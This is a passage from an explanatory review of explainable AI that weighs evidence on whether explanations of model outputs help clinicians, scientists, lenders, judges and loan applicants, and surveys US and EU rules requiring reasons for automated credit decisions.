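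Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Seeing a list of five possible diagnoses didn't significantly improve accuracy over working alone, even though doctors are used to thinking in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

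These figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the advice differed as well as the explanation. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its diagnosis was right in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% for its shorter answers and 65% for the first item on its lists. Radiologists who just followed the advice would therefore have scored five points higher with the step-by-step answers than with the shorter ones. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point advantage runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists. To isolate the explanation's effect, a trial would have to give both groups the same diagnoses and show only one group the reasoning.

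Dermatologists have also done slightly better with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with a model's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

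In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without a model, then with a model's predictions, and then with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. It rose to 88.5% with the heat maps, but this further increase was not statistically significant and could have come from looking at the scans again.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias, including the neurosurgeon study. Some of the eight didn't test diagnosis. In one, 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted Grad-CAM explanations. In another, 118 people who weren't medical experts preferred counterfactual images to LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation.

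### What doctors and patients prefer

Studies of preference are easier to run than trials of diagnosis, and their results are usually more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. These effects are beneficial only if the dermatologists were also right more often. Kayser and colleagues' participants preferred the written explanations that led them to accept more errors, and Teng's students became just as confident when the explanation was false as when it was true.

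According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations.

That preference makes sense, since patients want to know what they could change, but it is also risky. Suppose a model would predict a lower risk of heart failure for a patient if the X-ray showed no pacemaker. This counterfactual could accurately explain the model, but nobody should take it as advice about treatment. The danger is greater with a feature such as weight or blood pressure, because the counterfactual sounds like something a doctor would say.

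### Whether validation should replace explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against explaining single outputs to clinicians in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argue that a heat map doesn't show what the model found in a region, so doctors have to guess, and tend to assume the model found what a good doctor would have seen. An explanation can therefore make a wrong output look well founded, and a doctor can't tell from a single explanation whether a particular decision is right.

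They recommend thorough validation instead, on data from the hospital that developed the model and from other hospitals, and they warn against requiring explanations before a model can be used. They accept, though, that explanations can help developers find faults by studying a model's behaviour across many cases.

Much practical advice to doctors now puts validation first. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting a tool: what decision the tool changes, whether researchers studied similar patients, how the developers defined the outcome, what they compared the tool with, how it performs on outcomes that matter, what happens when it is wrong, and who is accountable. The list does not include whether the tool explains its outputs.

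One reply is that validation can miss false cues. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* points out that data from each clinic, laboratory or device has its own bias, and presents explanation as a way to check whether a model uses signs of disease or traces of the equipment. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, for example, could have passed a test at any hospital that treated asthmatic patients aggressively. This is a strong argument for explanations in developers' work, where Ghassemi and colleagues already accept them, but it doesn't show that a doctor needs a heat map for every patient.

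A better argument for explaining single outputs is that validation only measures a model's accuracy across groups of patients. A model may be right for 90% of patients like this one, but the doctor may know something about this patient that the model doesn't, as in the earlier example of the slipped oxygen sensor. An explanation can show whether that information matters for the output. Few trials have tested this. Xu and colleagues' participants, for example, saw only a photograph, without the history and examination that a doctor would normally have. The trials may therefore underestimate how useful explanations are when the doctor knows something the model doesn't, which is when explanations have most to offer.

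Phuntsho and colleagues' review showed that developers often skip validation. This also makes validation harder to recommend as a replacement for explanations, but a missing validation study is a reason to run one. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians saw heat maps that highlighted irrelevant details, and the biased models still lowered their accuracy by about nine points. Comparing outputs for patients above and below 80 could have exposed the model that relied on age.

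On the present evidence, Ghassemi and colleagues are right about priorities, though the results with radiologists and dermatologists count against ruling out explanations for clinicians altogether. Validating the model alone also can't show what doctors will do with its output. To test this before adding explanations to a tool, a hospital could adapt Jabbour and colleagues' design and have some of its own clinicians use the tool with and without explanations, on cases that include known errors.

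## Scientific research

In scientific research, a learned relationship that conflicts with existing knowledge may be a discovery, whereas in medicine it usually suggests a problem with the model. A biologist may train a network to predict where proteins attach to DNA even when those locations have already been measured. The aim is to find out which DNA patterns the network relied on, since those patterns may also matter in living cells.

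An explanation of a model's output can suggest which features cause an outcome, but it can't establish that they do, because a feature's score describes a cause in the world only under strict conditions. Researchers can often test such a hypothesis more directly than a hospital could. They can alter a molecule, edit a genome or change one part of a simulation, and see whether the outcome changes.

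### A new class of antibiotics

A well-known example is *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), in which Wong and colleagues measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and used them to predict both properties for about 12 million other compounds.

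Chemists want to know what high-scoring compounds have in common, because a shared structure gives them a family of molecules to modify and improve. A list of the compounds doesn't show this, so Wong and colleagues looked for a "rationale" in each promising molecule, meaning a part that was enough by itself for the model to predict antibiotic activity. A search program removed atoms and bonds piece by piece and kept the fragments that still got a high score. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible class.

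The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in these classes. One class worked against *S. aureus* strains that resist the antibiotic methicillin (MRSA), and it reduced MRSA infections in mice. These results are stronger evidence that the explanations helped if the compounds outside the classes had equally high predicted scores. If their scores were lower, choosing by prediction alone might have worked as well.

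Prediction alone has found antibiotics. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 compounds and used its predictions to identify halicin, an antibiotic with a new mechanism of action. The rationales added a hypothesis about which part of the molecule mattered.

The rationales didn't show how the compounds kill bacteria. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds break down the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria need to produce energy. Success in mice is also an early step. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, about 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail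 before or during the first phase of human trials.

### DNA patterns tested by editing

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one recognises a short sequence called a motif, but nearby motifs also affect where it attaches. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied this in mouse stem cells by training a network called BPNet to predict, base by base, where four transcription factors attach. The data covered 147,974 stretches of DNA, each 1,000 bases long.

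A feature attribution method scored how much each base contributed to the predicted binding, and another program grouped similar high-scoring stretches into 51 motifs. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of those came from sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. A method that looks for common sequences would pick out the whole copied sequence, while the attributions highlighted only the short parts that affected the prediction.

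Avsec and colleagues then tested the network by inserting one motif into random DNA, adding a second at various distances, and recording how the predicted binding changed. A motif for the protein Sox2 increased the predicted binding of another protein, Nanog, but a Nanog motif had no effect on Sox2's predicted binding. As the distance between motifs increased, Nanog's predicted binding also rose and fell about every 10.5 bases, roughly one turn of the DNA helix.

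To test the one-way relationship in cells, the team chose a region with both motifs and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other. They made three independent cell lines for each edit. Changing the Sox2 motif eliminated Sox2 binding there and greatly reduced Nanog binding nearby. Changing the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding but left Sox2 binding largely unchanged. Both results matched the network's predictions.

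This is good evidence for a causal relationship, though it comes from only one region. The edits didn't change the distance between the motifs, so they didn't directly test the 10.5-base pattern. The evidence for that pattern is that it appears in both the spacing of motifs across the genome and the original binding measurements. Moving a motif by about five bases, to the opposite side of the helix, would test the pattern more directly.

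The explanation helped the team decide which bases to edit, but it didn't capture everything the network had learned. In a separate test, Avsec and colleagues used a simple model to predict how removing Oct4 or Sox2 from the cells would change how accessible their DNA was. The model's predictions were better when it used the network's internal numbers than when it used the list of motifs extracted from the network.

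Experiments on a network are much cheaper than experiments on cells, so researchers can run far more of them. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* reports tests of 138 motif pairs on models of 189 human cell types. These results show what the models have learned, but researchers still need to test each pair in cells before treating it as a biological finding.

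### Building new DNA sequences

Researchers can also test learned patterns by building new DNA that contains them. In *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023) designed enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch on a gene in particular cells. They started with random 500-base sequences. At each step, a program tried every possible single-base change and kept the one that most increased a network's score for Kenyon cells, a type of neuron in the fruit fly brain.

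The team put 13 of these sequences, each with 10 or 15 changes, into flies next to a gene for a fluorescent protein. Ten of them switched the gene on specifically in Kenyon cells. The other three may have failed because the flies had lost their Kenyon cells, not because the network's designs were wrong. Four of six designs for another cell type also worked.

The program used only the network's scores, but the attributions suggested why the designs worked. The first changes tended to destroy short sequences that lowered the score. The team took these to be binding sites for repressors, proteins that keep an enhancer switched off. To test this, they added such sequences to working enhancers without changing the sites that seemed to activate them, and every enhancer they tested stopped working.

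Taskiran and colleagues also designed enhancers directly from the learned motifs, by placing binding sites for known activators into random DNA. With four kinds of site, the network's scores rose about as high as they had after 15 single-base changes, so the explanation didn't improve on the scores that prediction alone could reach. It did show which parts were dispensable, and a 49-base piece with three motifs still worked in flies.

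In *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo*, Chen, Loubiere and colleagues (2026) used scores alone to design five enhancers each for the heart, the limbs and the central nervous system. All 15 were active in the intended tissue. Designs for single regions of the brain did less well. Both forebrain designs worked, but one was also strongly active outside the brain, mostly in the limbs. One of the two midbrain designs was inactive, and a fault in the DNA construct made the other's result impossible to interpret.

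Attributions helped explain a side effect. All five limb enhancers were also weakly active in parts of the face and trunk. The team had compared scores only for the heart, limbs and nervous system, so the scores did not reveal this activity. But attributions had shown that the limb model relied heavily on the motif for TWIST1, a protein also present in those parts of the face and trunk.

### Climate models with a known right answer

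Climate scientists can't warm part of the Pacific to test whether it affects rainfall elsewhere. They can run that test in a physical simulation, but they often just compare a heat map explaining a network's output with what they know. For example, the map for a network that recognises El Niño years should highlight the tropical Pacific. A match doesn't show that the map reflects what the network used.

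Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore built a problem with a known right answer. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points showing how much warmer or cooler than usual the water was. They gave each point its own curve linking temperature to an effect on an imaginary regional climate, then added up the effects:

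F(X) = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

The true contribution of point i is Cᵢ(Xᵢ). A network learned to predict 99% of the variation in F, so any large error in an attribution had to come mainly from the explanation method.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, did the same for a convolutional network that classified images by whether circles or squares covered more of the image. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the true contributions. The first column gives averages over 100,000 test maps, and the second gives approximate values for example images.

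| Method | Sea temperatures | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable |
| Gradient multiplied by input | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, positive signals only | not comparable | 0.1–0.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, combined rules | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The gradient failed on the sea temperatures because it measures how the output changes as a point warms, rather than how much that point's temperature contributed to the output. Suppose each degree of warming at one point raises the output by 2, and the water there is one degree cooler than usual. The gradient is +2, but the point's contribution is −2. Since water is cooler than usual about as often as it is warmer, the gradient and the contribution have the same sign only about half the time.

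The two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation gave very different results for the same network. The version that follows only positive signals couldn't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, so it marked both circles and squares as support for the answer. A climate scientist using this version could conclude that a patch of ocean made a drought more likely when it had made the drought less likely.

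Even a change of units can alter an explanation. In an image test, researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Several methods then highlighted only the outlines of the shapes and gave no importance to their bodies, because these methods multiply by the input value and the shapes' pixels were now zero. Such methods would likewise give no importance to a temperature of 0 °C if the data were in Celsius, but could give it some if the data were in kelvin. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem if the user shifts the baseline too.

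Both tests probably make the methods look better than they are. Each point affected the imaginary climate independently of the others, so the methods didn't have to divide up a shared effect like the extra point in the ward patient's score. The 2021 paper acknowledges that real physical systems may be more complex. Neither study tested whether explanations help scientists choose better hypotheses than predictions do.

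The second study also included a realistic task, counting atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour. The network was given maps of wind and moisture and was right 62% of the time on new cases. For one correct prediction, the explanation methods produced very different maps. Experts had marked where the rivers were, but Mamalakis and colleagues point out that these labels can't be used to tell which explanation map is right, because the network may have used patterns elsewhere.

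### When a surprising pattern is right

A scientist who sees several conflicting maps might choose the one that highlights the rivers because it fits a theory. That choice would make the map look like independent support for the theory when it isn't, and would discard any map that showed something new.

The Nanog study shows that judging a model by its agreement with the literature could miss findings that experiments support. Earlier research had reported a combined motif to which Sox2 and Nanog attach together. Avsec and colleagues didn't find it among the patterns BPNet had learned, which might have looked like a failure of the network. But the team's binding data showed no sign that the proteins used the combined motif, and the CRISPR edits supported the looser, one-way relationship that the network had learned instead.

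This relationship was surprising but plausible. Biologists already knew that Sox2 and Nanog interact, and had long suspected that the turns of the DNA helix might matter for some proteins. Halicin is a clearer case of something unlikely proving real, since its structure was unlike that of known antibiotics, although the surprising result there was a model's prediction rather than an explanation of one.

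A surprising pattern can also come from the measurement method. Researchers can find accessible DNA by cutting it with an enzyme, DNase I, and seeing where the cuts fall. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and *ChromBPNet* shows that a network trained on such data learned this bias, much as the hospital's model learned to recognise its scanner. After the researchers used a second network to account for the bias, the attributions for one example region highlighted the motifs of two transcription factors instead.

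Independent measurements are a better filter than existing theory. *JASPAR 2026*, an update to a public motif database, includes patterns extracted from BPNet models for 240 human transcription factors. Its curators checked the patterns against binding experiments done outside living cells. This check removes many errors, but it could also exclude a real pattern that appears only when several proteins act together in a cell.

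### Choosing which predictions to test

Researchers usually have far more predictions than they can test, so they need to know which ones are most likely to be right. Explanations are badly suited to this because nobody can read 12 million of them, and there is rarely a known right answer to check them against. A program can sort that many confidence scores in seconds, and researchers can check the scores against past results.

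Researchers often train several models on the same task and compare their predictions, because disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. Wong and colleagues used groups of models in this way for the antibiotics, and Chen and colleagues averaged the predictions of six models for each tissue. Chen's team also chose their models by positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct. It was at least 70.6% for natural enhancers that the models had not seen. If each of the 15 designs had a 70.6% chance of working, the chance of all 15 working would be less than 1%. The designs had very high scores, so they were probably more likely to work than the average positive prediction.

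AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Biologists generally trust the local shape where the score is above 90 and avoid interpreting parts that score below 50. A separate score covers how the parts are positioned relative to each other, since confidence can be high for the shape of two parts but low for how they fit together. A biologist can use these scores to decide which parts need an experiment without knowing why the model predicted that shape.

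Confidence measures are less reliable for candidate molecules that differ greatly from the training data. Several models trained on the same compounds can make the same mistake about a new type of molecule, and the guarantee behind prediction sets no longer holds. An explanation may help here if it shows that a high score depends on an artifact of the measuring equipment.

### Learning mechanisms from models

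Neural networks now predict or control some physical systems better than human-made models do, so they may contain useful ideas that scientists don't yet have. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) propose using explanations to extract these ideas and express them as simple mechanisms that should also hold under new conditions.

One example is a video of a swinging pendulum. A network called an autoencoder compresses each frame into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the frame from them. If it is limited to two numbers, these can turn out to be the pendulum's angle and speed of rotation. A second program then combines terms from a library to find the shortest equation that describes how these numbers change. For an ideal pendulum of length L, it should find the textbook law, in which the angle θ accelerates at −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity.

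Such an equation may be less accurate than the network. Vinuesa and colleagues accept this and compare the equation to Kepler's elliptical orbits, which they say were less accurate than Ptolemy's system but revealed a simpler structure that led to further progress. The proposal works only if there is a simple mechanism to find. A network could instead predict well by combining thousands of weak associations, and any short equation would then leave out most of what it had learned.

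The best evidence for using explanations in scientific research comes from fluid mechanics. Researchers used SHAP to identify the structures in a turbulent flow that mattered most to a network's predictions. They then trained a control program to weaken those structures, which worked better than training it to reduce drag directly. This tests the SHAP scores against the flow itself, which responds to the control whether or not the scores were faithful. But a more detailed goal can also make learning easier, so a fair comparison should include a program trained to weaken structures chosen without SHAP.

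Vinuesa and colleagues warn that an explanation can be faithful and still mean nothing to an expert, or can create a false sense of understanding. Working out cause and effect at every point in a flow takes too much computation, so researchers do it on a compressed version of the data and use SHAP to link the results back to physical regions. An error in either step could look like a physical mechanism. Vinuesa and colleagues call for better ways to check whether explanations match real causes and stay stable when conditions change.

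They also suggest treating inconsistent attributions as a sign that a model is uncertain. This might reveal faults that a confidence score misses, but attributions can also vary between equally accurate models, as in the earlier example of the two blood tests.

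## Lending and criminal justice

An applicant refused a loan can't test the lender's model and may get only a short list of reasons. The applicant wants to know why they were refused and what would change the decision. The loan officer wants to know how far to rely on the model's score, and a judge needs to know the same about a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending.

Loan applicants who are refused care about causes because they want to know what to change, and advice on that works only if it reflects how different parts of their finances affect one another. A confidence score is of little use to them once the lender has decided. Defendants often can't change the factors behind their risk score before the hearing, such as age and past convictions, so an explanation is mainly useful to them for finding a mistake in the record or contesting the decision.

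### What an applicant would have to do

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have reversed a refusal. This may not work as recourse, because when an applicant changes one thing in real life, other things may change too.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which a lender approves a loan when

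salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, which is $25,000 too low, so the lender refuses the loan. The table shows three ways to make up the difference.

| | Salary | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Counterfactual: higher salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Counterfactual: more savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
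| Smaller raise that also increases savings | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

People in this example save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings. Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total. The raise in the first counterfactual is two and a half times as large as the applicant needs, because it is calculated with savings held fixed.

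A program that looks for the smallest change in dollars would recommend $5,000 more in savings, a 20% increase. It would not choose the last row, which changes the two inputs by $13,000 in total. But the last row requires only one action, a 13% raise. An applicant with a better job offer may find the raise easier, and one who expects a tax refund may prefer to save.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that, in general, the changes in a counterfactual are sure to work only if the features a person changes don't affect any others. The savings plan meets this condition because savings don't affect salary. Side effects can also make advice fail. In another of their examples, a counterfactual recommends moving a rice paddy uphill to increase the predicted yield, but the higher site is colder, so the prediction may not change.

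The better advice depends on the equation for savings being correct. If the applicant spends the whole raise, the total will be $210,000 and the lender will refuse again. The method also assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes and that the lender will not change its formula in the meantime. A lender rarely knows enough about one person's finances to guarantee any of this.

In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed counterfactual methods that work on any model and concluded that the main ones reveal correlations rather than causes. That is a fair objection to using the methods' results as advice, but not to the claim that those results are faithful to the model.

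### Raising a score without becoming a better borrower

Advice that wins approval may not make an applicant more likely to repay. Suppose a lender's records show that people with more credit cards repay more often, because other banks offer cards mainly to reliable borrowers. The lender requires an estimated 70% chance of repayment, and its model correctly estimates one applicant's chance at 60%. Opening two cards and never using them would raise the estimate to 72%, so the counterfactual "with two more cards, you would have been approved" is faithful to the model. But the applicant's actual chance of repaying would still be 60%.

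*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome, from improvement, which makes the outcome better. Paying off an expensive debt could be an improvement if it leaves the applicant with more money for the new loan's instalments.

Gaming can hurt later applicants as well as the lender. If 100 applicants open cards they don't use, the lender expects 72 to repay but only 60 do. When the lender retrains the model on these cases, cards will count for less. Someone who has just opened two cards on the lender's advice may then be refused again.

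Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse this cycle for linear models. They use a causal graph to calculate how each recommended action changes both the applicant's features and the real outcome. The lender then retrains the model on the changed data until retraining no longer changes it. They prove that the process reaches this point if people's features don't respond too strongly to the model. On real and partly simulated credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave applicants less reason to manipulate features that don't affect repayment.

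The lender has to know the causal graph. Avasarala and colleagues also simplify how people behave. Under their assumptions about costs, the best action is the same for every applicant, whatever their finances. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome, and designing the model so that it stays accurate after people take them. Their method also requires correct causal knowledge.

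A lender could make gaming harder by keeping its reasons vague, but the law limits how vague they can be.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Applicants have 60 days to ask, according to the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains what counts as a reason in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

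The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored", so they have to be faithful to the model, but they don't have to be causes of default. A lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a main reason for its decision, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so an applicant can learn which factors decided the case and still not know what would change the decision.

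The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 45 and an applicant scores 30:

| | Income | Length of residence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average of those who just passed | 15 | 32 |
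| Average of all applicants | 30 | 34 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant is 5 points short on income and 12 short on residence, so residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 14 short on residence, so income is the main reason. Both answers describe the same model correctly, as with the two baselines for the ward patient's Shapley values. The choice of comparison group matters most when a model has many factors, because the CFPB advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

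These duties still apply in December 2026, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular, withdrawn on May 12, 2025, on giving reasons for decisions based on complex algorithms. Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the regulation it interprets. The agency has also amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none to the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its effects on a group.

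Colorado will add its own requirements on January 1, 2027. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This could help some applicants more than a list of reasons would, because they can correct a false record without knowing what caused the denial.

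### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The main European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The credit agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. If the Austrian court's account is right, the explanation didn't describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

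The Court ruled on February 27, 2025, that the GDPR entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The company must provide this explanation even if its model is complex. If it claims its method is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

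The Court added that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the ruling does not require the change to be possible or to make the person more likely to pay. In the earlier example, "a salary of $100,000 would have been enough" could qualify even though $85,000 would also have been enough.

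Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a separate right to an explanation. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The systems covered include those that assess creditworthiness and some that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the decision using a system's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation.

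Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right's practical effect also depends on when those rules take effect.

| Law | True account of the model? | Cause in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Yes, of the main factors scored | No |
| GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case | Yes, of how the system used the person's data | No |
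| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly: the system's role and the decision's main elements | No |

None of these laws requires an explanation to show that the decision was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports an argument by researchers in Germany that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong. A faithful explanation can't reveal that by itself, but it gives the applicant the actual reason for the decision, which they can then dispute. CK could challenge the agency because its account didn't match the refusal.

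### Experiments with loan and crime predictions

Loan officers and judges need to decide when to follow a score. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested this with 288 people recruited online, most of whom had little experience of approving loans. After eight practice requests with feedback, the participants decided whether to accept or reject eight loan requests. One group worked alone. A second saw the model's prediction, its confidence score and its test accuracy. Four other groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar cases, SHAP scores, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

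High confidence scores had the clearest effect. When the model's confidence was high, the odds that participants agreed with it were about 3.4 times as high as when its confidence was low, and participants found the decisions easier.

However, the confidence score was a poor guide to whether the model was right in the eight cases. The study's preprint shows that the model was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano told participants that the model was 83% accurate, but deliberately included enough errors to lower its accuracy to 62.5%. Participants tended to reject correct low-confidence predictions and accept incorrect high-confidence ones. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people respond to a confidence score, but not how well they would do with a calibrated one.

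SHAP scores and counterfactuals were both associated with slightly higher accuracy, but neither effect met the significance threshold Cau and Spano had set to account for testing several hypotheses. There were also no significant differences in direct comparisons between the groups. The abstract's statement that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

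In an exploratory analysis that was more favourable to counterfactuals, Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals made people rely more on correct predictions, but also tended to lower accuracy when the prediction was correct. These findings contradict each other, because anyone who agrees with a correct prediction gives the correct answer. The figures would be consistent if counterfactuals mainly helped people reject wrong predictions and had little effect on how they responded to correct ones. That would improve appropriate reliance, but a new experiment is needed to test it. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores.

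Cau and Spano also summarise an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending. It compared counterfactuals, similar cases and two kinds of feature scores as explanations. When users had some knowledge of the subject, scores showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction did best overall at helping them understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and adjust their trust. This was true of both simple and complex models.

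The loan participants' lack of experience may be one reason SHAP scores helped them less, though the experiments also differed in other ways. In another study that Cau and Spano describe, people estimated jail terms for 20 legal cases and relied more on a model with higher accuracy.

The loan experiment also used an unusual standard for judging participants' decisions. The dataset records whether each request should be accepted or rejected, not whether the borrower repaid, so a participant who approved a loan for someone who would have repaid it could be marked wrong.

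### Outcomes that lenders and courts never see

Lenders find out whether their borrowers repay, though it may take years, but they don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves 600 and refuses 400. The table shows two possible situations.

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 540 |
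| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 60 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 240 | 80 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 160 | 320 |
| Decisions that were right | 70% | 86% |

The lender sees only the first two rows, so its records would be identical in both situations. It knows that 90% of its borrowers repaid, but it can't tell whether it wrongly refused 80 people or 240. For the same reason, it can check the calibration of its scores only among people it approved.

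A loan officer who tries to learn from experience has the same problem, because only approved loans have outcomes to learn from. If the officer approves someone the model would refuse, the outcome will eventually show whether the approval was a mistake. This feedback can teach the officer to be more careful about approvals, but it can't show when the officer has refused someone the model would have been right to approve.

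Retraining on the lender's own borrowers may not correct the mistake either. If the lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, the new training data will include no repayment records for such people, so the model can't learn from that data that the rule is wrong. An explanation that lists "length of residence" would be faithful and could point the lender to a rule worth testing, but it can't provide the missing repayment records.

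The lender could get some of those outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 40 of the 400 and 24 repaid, it could estimate that about 60% of the whole group would have repaid, give or take about 15 percentage points. This would suggest that the first situation is closer to the truth, but 16 borrowers would have defaulted. The lender could also lend to refused applicants who have followed its advice. If they repay less often than the model predicts, the advice may have encouraged gaming.

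When a court detains a defendant until trial, it can't find out whether release would have been safe. Even when it releases someone, it usually learns only about new arrests or convictions, and some crimes never lead to an arrest. Heavier policing in one neighbourhood can also make its residents look more likely to reoffend.

A court can hardly release people at random when it believes they are dangerous. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can instead compare strict judges with lenient ones. If lenient judges release many more defendants and few extra crimes follow, strict judges are probably detaining people who could safely be released. This comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

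## Language models that explain themselves

A credit model outputs a score, and the lender has to work out the reasons separately, whereas a chatbot can write an explanation of its own answer. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, and it produces the explanation like all its text, one word or part of a word at a time. The explanation is usually fluent and sensible, whether or not it describes what produced the answer.

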